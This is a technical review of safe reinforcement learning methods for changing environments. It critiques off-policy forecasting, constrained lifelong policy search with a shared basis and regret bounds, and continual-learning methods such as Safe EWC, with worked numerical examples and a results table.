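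The tested algorithm also goes well beyond what the theorems cover. It predicts each episode from several hundred past values (the paper gives both 300 and 400) and uses a different instrument from theirs, made of logged returns and normalised weighted returns. With 400 past values, a linear rule has about 400 coefficients, and a log of 2,000 episodes leaves only 1,200 for fitting them. Chandak and colleagues note that the learning rate and early stopping were important for avoiding overfitting. The results are evidence that the approach can work in simulators, but they don't test the theorems' convergence guarantees.

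### Wear that doesn't show in performance

OPEN's main assumption fails when two systems perform equally well now but will perform differently later. Chandak and colleagues give the example of an industrial motor that degrades without any effect on performance until it breaks down. A log collected before the breakdown shows constant performance, so any rule learned from it predicts that performance will stay constant.

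More data from the same policy may not reveal damage caused by the agent's own actions. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers component changes that leave the distribution of trajectories under the current policy unchanged. One example is damage to an arm joint that a robot's current task never uses. The paper's method tests the machine with targeted actions before the next task is known. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026) deals with a robot whose resistance to wear can't be identified from safe experience. An operator who collects only safe data may therefore lack some of the information needed to evaluate a more demanding policy.

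The maintenance benchmark in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar structure. A machine's hidden wear rises with use, and repairs remove only part of it. Two machines that look healthy can therefore differ in how soon they will degrade and how well repairs will work. A longer history helps because it shows how much each machine has been used and how often it has been repaired. A history of performance alone may not help if both machines have worked perfectly so far.

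Sometimes engineers can calculate the wear directly. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) trains a robot to complete tasks while preserving its tools. The method estimates a tool's remaining life from its shape, its material and the forces on it, using a standard simulation of mechanical stress. This requires a physical model, and OPEN was designed to work without one, but it gives a warning before performance drops.

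Chandak and colleagues considered assuming that the hidden condition, rather than performance, follows a pattern. They argue that this assumption wouldn't be enough, because the analyst would also need to know how the condition affects each policy's performance. The hidden condition can also be impossible to infer from a log.

Like trend forecasts, OPEN's forecasts can go beyond the range of the data. The toy robot's motors keep about 90% of their strength during the 100 logged days, so the log would contain no sign of it if they failed completely once they dropped to half strength.

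### From a consistent estimate to a confidence interval

The consistency theorems don't bound the forecast's error after 2,000 episodes, so they can't support a safety test. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that OPEN gives only point estimates, and they advise against using it in safety-critical settings as it stands. They say practitioners face a tough choice between methods that provide confidence intervals but assume stationarity and a method that handles the change but provides no intervals.

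The wild bootstrap that SPIN uses for its intervals doesn't carry over directly, because under active change each episode depends on the actions in earlier ones, and because the inputs to OPEN's regression are noisy estimates. An interval would have to account for this noise, for the second set of weights, and for the errors that build up from applying the rule repeatedly.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives confidence intervals for a related problem, in which a model changes the data it later learns from. For example, a bank uses predictions of default to set its lending policy, the policy changes how borrowers behave, and the bank then retrains its model on their new behaviour. The paper extends a 2025 conference paper on the same problem.

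Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters after $t$ rounds if every round had unlimited data, and let $\hat\theta_t$ be the parameters estimated from real samples. If $G(\theta)$ stands for the best parameters for the data that result from deploying $\theta$, the error in the next round is

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}=\big(\hat\theta_{t+1}-G(\hat\theta_t)\big)+\big(G(\hat\theta_t)-G(\theta_t)\big).$$

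The error in each round's estimate includes that round's sampling error and error inherited from earlier rounds. Error is inherited because an error in the deployed model changes the data for the next round. A standard confidence interval accounts only for the current round's sampling error. Suppose there is a single parameter and 80% of the error carries over from each round to the next. After many rounds, the total variance is $1/(1-0.8^2)\approx2.8$ times the variance from one round, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 76% of the time.

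Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the total variance and estimate it by slightly varying the deployed model and measuring how the data change. For a fixed number of rounds, their confidence intervals become valid as the sample in each round grows. In their experiments, intervals computed without the inherited error missed the true value far too often, even after repeated retraining.

These intervals cover the parameters of a model that its owner has already deployed and retrained several times. OPEN's user instead wants to predict how an untried policy will perform from only a log of a different policy. A similar interval for OPEN would have to account for uncertainty about how the environment responds to the new policy's actions, and the log may contain few examples of those actions being taken several episodes in a row.

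## Safety as a limit on the policy's parameters

In *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) base safety on limits that engineers have worked out in advance, rather than on forecasts or confidence intervals computed from data on returns. Their agent learns a series of tasks with different dynamics, such as stabilising quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) that differ in inertia. In each round it gets one task, new or familiar, and the tasks can come in any order. The agent has to find a good policy for every task while keeping each policy's parameters inside an allowed set.

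### Linear limits and a shared basis

Let $v$ be the list of a policy's parameters, such as the gains of a controller. For each task, the user supplies a matrix $A$ and a list $b$, and the policy is allowed if

$$A v\le b .$$

Each row is one linear limit. A mass on a spring with a damper, which is one of the paper's test systems, shows where such limits can come from. Suppose the policy pushes the mass with a force of $v_1$ times its displacement plus $v_2$ times its velocity. The mass then moves as if the spring constant were lower by $v_1$ and the damping lower by $v_2$, and it settles down only if both remain positive. If the spring constant is 3, the damping is 2 and the engineer wants a margin of 0.5, the limits are $v_1\le2.5$ and $v_2\le1.5$. (These numbers are invented.)

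To transfer knowledge between tasks, Bou Ammar and colleagues write the parameters for task $t$ as

$$v_t=L\,s_t .$$

All tasks share the matrix $L$, called the basis, and each task has its own short list of coefficients $s_t$. The agent can learn a new task faster because it has to find only a few coefficients.

Sharing a basis also means that learning one task changes the policies for all the others. Suppose the basis is the single column $(1,1)$ and an old task has the coefficient 0.5 and the limit $v_1+v_2\le1$. Its parameters are $(0.5,0.5)$, which meet the limit exactly. If a new task changes the basis to $(2,1)$, the old task's parameters become $(1,0.5)$ and break the limit. Reducing the old coefficient to one third gives $(0.67,0.33)$, which meets the limit again. The agent therefore has to enforce the limits of every task it has seen, not just the current one.

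After $r$ rounds, the full problem is

$$\min_{L,S}\;\sum_{j=1}^{r}\eta\,\ell_{t_j}(L s_{t_j})+\mu_1\|S\|^2+\mu_2\|L\|^2$$

subject to $A_tLs_t\le b_t$ for every task seen so far, with the eigenvalues of $LL^\top$ between $p$ and $q$. Here $\ell_{t_j}$ is the loss on the task in round $j$, $\eta$ is a weight, and $S$ collects the coefficients of all tasks. The terms with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ penalise large values. The limits $p$ and $q$ keep the shared columns from shrinking to nothing or growing without bound.

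The paper swaps $p$ and $q$ in later equations, so this account uses the first version, where $p$ is the lower limit. That version states the condition for $LL^\top$. If $L$ has fewer columns than rows, $LL^\top$ always has an eigenvalue of zero, so $p$ cannot be positive. The condition makes sense for $L^\top L$, which the paper uses when it solves the problem.

### Optimise, then project

In the first of two steps each round, the algorithm ignores the limits and looks for the parameters that would have minimised the total loss over all rounds so far plus the penalty on size, a rule called "follow the regularized leader". Because $L$ and the coefficients $s_t$ multiply each other, they are hard to optimise together, so the algorithm alternates between them, improving one while holding the other fixed.

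The result may break the limits, so the second step projects it onto the allowed set by moving it to the nearest allowed point. With the limit $v_1+v_2\le1$, the point $(1,1)$ moves to $(0.5,0.5)$. A point already in the set stays where it is.

The nearest allowed point doesn't always have the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is $(v_1-1)^2+9(v_2-1)^2$, so errors in $v_2$ matter more. The loss is 2.5 at $(0.5,0.5)$ but only 0.9 at $(0.1,0.9)$, which is also allowed. A projection that measured distance by the accumulated losses would find this better point. Bou Ammar and colleagues first define the projection that way, but it takes a lot of computation because it involves every loss since the first round. They therefore replace the current loss with its tangent and measure distance only by the penalty terms, which gives a weighted Euclidean distance.

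The actual projection applies to $L$ and $S$ and again alternates between them:

1. With the coefficients fixed, a semidefinite program finds $X=L^\top L$. This is an optimisation over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and standard software can solve it efficiently.
2. With $L$ fixed, a second-order cone program finds the coefficients. It can handle limits on the lengths of vectors as well as linear limits.

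Both programs use slack variables, which measure how much room remains under each limit. At the point $(0.2,0.3)$, for example, the limit $v_1+v_2\le1$ has a slack of 0.5. The algorithm also caps the slack to stop parameters from drifting far away when the allowed set is unbounded.

The semidefinite program controls only the length of each task's parameter vector, since $s^\top Xs=\|Ls\|^2$, and a vector of the right length can point in an unsafe direction. The cone program has to enforce the safety limits, and it may have no solution. If the basis is the single column $(1,1)$ and a task requires $v_1\ge1$ and $v_2\le0.5$, no coefficient satisfies both. The paper gives no fallback for this case, so its guarantee of safe parameters holds only if the basis can represent a safe policy for every task.

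The paper also has a sign error that an implementation needs to correct. The squared distance between $v$ and an earlier solution $\tilde v$ contains the term $-2\tilde v\cdot v$, but the paper prints the corresponding terms with a plus sign. In the two-parameter example, the plus sign would move $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ instead of $(0.5,0.5)$.

### The regret bound

Bou Ammar and colleagues judge their learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They prove that with $\eta=1/\sqrt R$, the regret after $R$ rounds satisfies

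$$\sum_{j=1}^{R}\big(\ell_{t_j}(\hat\theta_j)-\ell_{t_j}(u)\big)=O(\sqrt R)$$

for every fixed allowed choice $u$, where $\hat\theta_j$ contains the projected $L$ and $S$ in use in round $j$. If the regret is $2\sqrt R$, for example, it is 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000. The average per round falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The paper states that the regret of earlier lifelong learners grows in proportion to $R$, so that their average doesn't fall.

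The proof has four steps:

1. The limits and the cap on the slack keep the parameters $v$ bounded. This needs enough independent limits. The single limit $v_1+v_2\le1$ would not do, since it allows $(100,-99)$.
2. The policies are Gaussian, meaning that each action is a weighted sum of state features plus normal noise. If the actions and features are bounded too, the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is bounded.
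3. The limits $p$ and $q$ bound $L$, and with it the coefficients, so the gradient with respect to $L$ and $S$ has length at most some constant $G$.
4. Each round therefore changes the projected solution by at most $\eta G$, and the regret is at most $\eta RG^2+D/\eta$. The constant $D$ depends on the size of $u$ and the starting point.

A large $\eta$ raises the first term because the learner changes too much after each round, and a small $\eta$ raises the second because the learner learns slowly. Setting $\eta=1/\sqrt R$ gives $(G^2+D)\sqrt R$, but the user has to choose $R$ in advance.

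The proof does not rely on any assumption about the order of the tasks, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the order. The constant in the bound grows in proportion to the number of different tasks. If every round brought a new task, the bound would grow as $R^{3/2}$ and the guaranteed average would get worse over time, so the agent must see the same tasks many times.

### What the regret measures

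The loss in the theorem is the average negative log-probability of the observed actions:

$$\ell_t(v)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m}\log\pi_v\big(u_m^{(i)}\mid x_m^{(i)}\big),$$

where $u_m^{(i)}$ and $x_m^{(i)}$ are the action and state at step $m$ of trajectory $i$. For a Gaussian policy, this is a constant plus a multiple of the squared difference between the observed action and the policy's average action. It doesn't contain the cost of the trajectory. The derivation starts from expected cost, takes a logarithm and then puts the cost into a constant. Suppose the log contains the action 2 in a state with the single feature 1. The loss is lowest at $v=2$, whether the action worked perfectly or crashed the machine. A low regret therefore means that the policies reproduce the observed actions almost as well as a fixed choice could. It doesn't show that they perform well.

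Even if the loss included costs, the comparison would be incomplete, because the trajectories come from the learner's own policies and a different policy would have visited other states. Estimating that policy's cost from these trajectories is an off-policy problem, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces each loss with its tangent at the previous solution. This would be fine for convex losses, because the regret on the tangents would be at least as large as the true regret. But the loss is not convex in $L$ and $S$ together, and neither is the allowed set. For example, suppose there is a single parameter $v=Ls$, with the limit $Ls\le1$ and $L$ between 0.5 and 2. The pairs $(0.5,2)$ and $(2,0.5)$ are both allowed, but their midpoint $(1.25,1.25)$ gives $Ls\approx1.56$, which exceeds the limit. The usual argument that a small change before projection causes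 only a small change after it requires a convex set, and the paper doesn't explain why it would hold here. If $L$ is fixed and only the coefficients change, both the loss and the set are convex and the standard argument works.

The fixed choice $u$ contains a separate policy for each task, but these policies cannot change over time. Suppose the best gain for a task is 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second, and the loss is the squared distance from the best gain. The best fixed gain is then 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25 per round. A learner can therefore have zero regret with this same average loss, even though a policy that changed with the best gain would have zero loss.

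For the same reason, the theorem gives little assurance about a motor that wears a little every day. If the operator treats all the days as one task, the learner only has to match a fixed policy. If each day counts as a new task, the bound grows faster than the number of rounds.

### Springs, poles and quadrotors

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the spring-mass system, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor. They created ten tasks for each system by varying its physical properties. In each round, the learner observed 50 trajectories of 150 steps from one task. The number of rounds ranged from 150 for the spring to 10,000 for the quadrotor. The quadrotor policies controlled four rotor speeds using six state variables that matter for stability, and started from a standard linear controller.

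The experiments compared the new method with two others. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm learned each task separately and received 50 extra trajectories per iteration to make the comparison fairer. PG-ELLA, an earlier lifelong learner, also shares a basis but has no safety limits. The new method started with better policies than both and learned faster on all three systems. Values of $p$ and $q$ between 0.1 and 10 gave similar average costs.

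These performance results come from tasks without safety limits, so they don't show how much the limits reduce performance. The researchers tested safety separately. For the spring and the cart, they gave the learner the same task in every round and plotted two of the policy's parameters. The new method kept these parameters in the safe region, while the other methods could let them leave it. On the quadrotor, the new method had safe parameters after one observation of the task, compared with 545 for the ordinary algorithm and 510 for PG-ELLA.

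The difference is large because the new method projects its parameters onto the safe set, while the other two are not given the limits and can enter the set only by chance or because good policies happen to lie there. Projecting the ordinary algorithm's parameters after each update would also have made them safe after one observation. A projection needs only $A$ and $b$, so it could make the parameters safe even before the first observation. This would be useful because one observation in these experiments is 7,500 steps of flight.

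The plotted safety tests also repeat a single task, so they don't test whether learning one task pushes the parameters of another outside its limits. This can happen because the tasks share a basis, and the algorithm is designed to prevent it by including all previous tasks in the projection.

### Safe parameters and harmful behaviour

A limit on the policy's parameters makes a machine safe only to the extent that it limits what the machine does. Bou Ammar and colleagues mention limits on joint torque, acceleration and position as possible uses. But torque is an action, so it depends on the state and on random noise as well as on $v$. Suppose the torque must stay below 1, the gain is 0.5, the state feature is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average torque is 0.5, but about 16% of the actions exceed the limit. If the feature doubles, the average torque rises to 1 and half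 of the actions exceed the limit. To turn a torque limit into a limit on the gain, the engineer must also bound the state and the noise.

The allowed set can also become outdated. In the spring example, a gain of $v_2=1$ leaves a net damping of 1. If wear reduces the damper's damping from 2 to 0.5, the net damping becomes −0.5 and the mass swings further and further. The gain still satisfies the limit of 1.5, so the algorithm would report no violation. The user can avoid this by supplying new limits for the worn system, but the algorithm doesn't detect wear or predict when the limits will need to change.

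Finally, a policy can satisfy a limit on its parameters and still perform badly. For example, gains of zero satisfy any upper limit on the size of the gains, but a cart-pole controller with zero gains lets the pole fall.

### When the safe set is unknown

Chandak and colleagues describe this method as perhaps the closest earlier work to their own and make two main criticisms. First, the user must know the safe set in advance. If safety means doing at least as well as an existing policy, SPIN has to find that set from data, and the set changes when the environment does. Second, the set may be non-convex, for instance when the policy is a neural network. The pairs $(0.5,2)$ and $(2,0.5)$ from the earlier example could be the weights of a tiny network that multiplies its input first by one number and then by the other. Linear limits can't describe all the safe weights even for this network.

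Chandak and colleagues also criticise optimising average past performance because it makes the policy lag behind changes, and they cite *Optimizing for the Future* as evidence. Suppose the best gain for a task was 0 for 100 rounds and then became 1. With a squared loss, the gain with the lowest total loss is one third after 50 more rounds and one half after 100. Announcing the change as a new task would reduce the lag, since the new task would have its own coefficients and old data would affect them only through the shared basis. But someone would have to notice the change and write down new limits.

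The criticisms are fair, but the method also avoids several weaknesses of SPIN. It never estimates the performance of an untried policy, so it needs no importance weights. The quadrotor's trajectories have 150 steps, so if the ratio at each step could reach 2, the largest importance weight would be about $10^{45}$, and no realistic log would give a useful bound.

The method also doesn't need a smooth trend or a forecast. If a robot is damaged or gets a new task, a projection can apply the right limits immediately, provided an engineer knows them. When the projection succeeds, the parameters satisfy the limits in every round, not just with probability $1-\alpha$.

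The choice of method therefore depends mostly on whether the user can specify a safe set. The operator of a recommender system usually can't, but has plenty of short episodes with recorded action probabilities. The two methods could also be combined. In the diabetes simulator, for example, a doctor could set ranges for the two dosing parameters, and SPIN could search only within them for a better policy. The ranges would limit the damage if the forecast were wrong, although they too would need revising if the patient's insulin sensitivity changed a lot.

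### Remembering to be safe

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2015 method as the first for safe continual learning. It notes that the method's tests used simple tasks and didn't measure forgetting, or how learning one task affects others. The paper identifies few later methods. One from 2024 controls formations of mobile robots, but its tests were also limited.

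Their own formulation defines safety by what the agent does. Each task has a cost function and a limit on the expected total cost. While learning a new task, the policy should respect the cost limits of all earlier tasks and perform nearly as well on them as it once did. They assume that changes are abrupt and that the agent is told when they happen. They treat the cost limits as soft, so some violations are acceptable as long as the average is low.

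There are three simulated tests. In two of them, a running robot loses and regains legs, with a change every million steps, and it must stay below a speed limit. In the third, a robotic arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, and it should not tip over a coffee mug that is in the way.

Their main proposal, Safe EWC, is based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method against forgetting in neural networks. After each task, EWC measures how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects the probabilities of the chosen actions. It then adds a penalty to the loss on later tasks,

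$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of the weight, $F_i$ is its importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights therefore change little. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

The table shows averages over five runs. Forgetting is the loss in performance when the robot returns to a task, as a share of what it had gained by learning.

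| Method | Two-legged robot: reward | Forgetting | Safety cost | Arm: success rate | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no safety or memory) | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO (safety only) | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID (safety only) | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC (memory only) | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
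| Safe EWC (both) | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

On the two-legged robot, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot less than the other methods in the table. But its cost varied widely, with a standard deviation of 452, so its advantage over CPO is uncertain. The result was clearer on a four-legged robot, where its cost was 312, compared with 801 for the best of the other safe methods. With the arm, it completed only 14% of its tasks. An arm that rarely completes its task probably has fewer chances to hit the mug, so Safe EWC's low cost there is weak evidence of skill.

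An agent can forget safety as well as skill, as happened with CPO. When the arm's task changed from the faucet to the button, its violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug was the same. They rose again when the button task came back later. Safe EWC avoided these spikes with the arm, but in the researchers' plots of cost during training, all the methods violated the limits more often at the start of a task. The 2015 method can't forget its limits on the parameters in this way, because its projection keeps the limits of every past task in the optimisation, but nobody has such a list of limits for the weights of a neural network.

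Two variants were less successful. One protected weights less if they had been associated with unsafe behaviour, and its cost on the two-legged robot was 6,294, hardly better than with ordinary EWC. The other added the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Coursey and colleagues suggest that this penalty may have been too weak. But all the figures they report for this variant are identical to those for PPO with EWC, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. This would happen if the added cost was a recorded number, because a recorded number doesn't depend on the weights and so doesn't change the gradient of the loss.

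Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to achieve both safety and memory, and they leave limits that must never be broken as an open problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* comes closer to such limits by checking individual actions. Its system starts with a budget for the total safety cost and divides what is left among the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, an action's safety cost can be at most 0.1. This threshold falls if the system predicts higher risk or predicts that conditions will change faster than the agent can adapt. The system replaces any action above the threshold with an allowed one.

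If the cost estimates are right and an allowed action always exists, no step costs more than its threshold. The paper states both assumptions, along with the need to detect and predict the current conditions accurately. Detection is easy in its driving test because the detector reads the traffic density, the other drivers' aggressiveness and the sensor noise from the simulator. A real car would have to infer other drivers' aggressiveness from their behavior, and an error could set the threshold too high just when the traffic becomes more dangerous.
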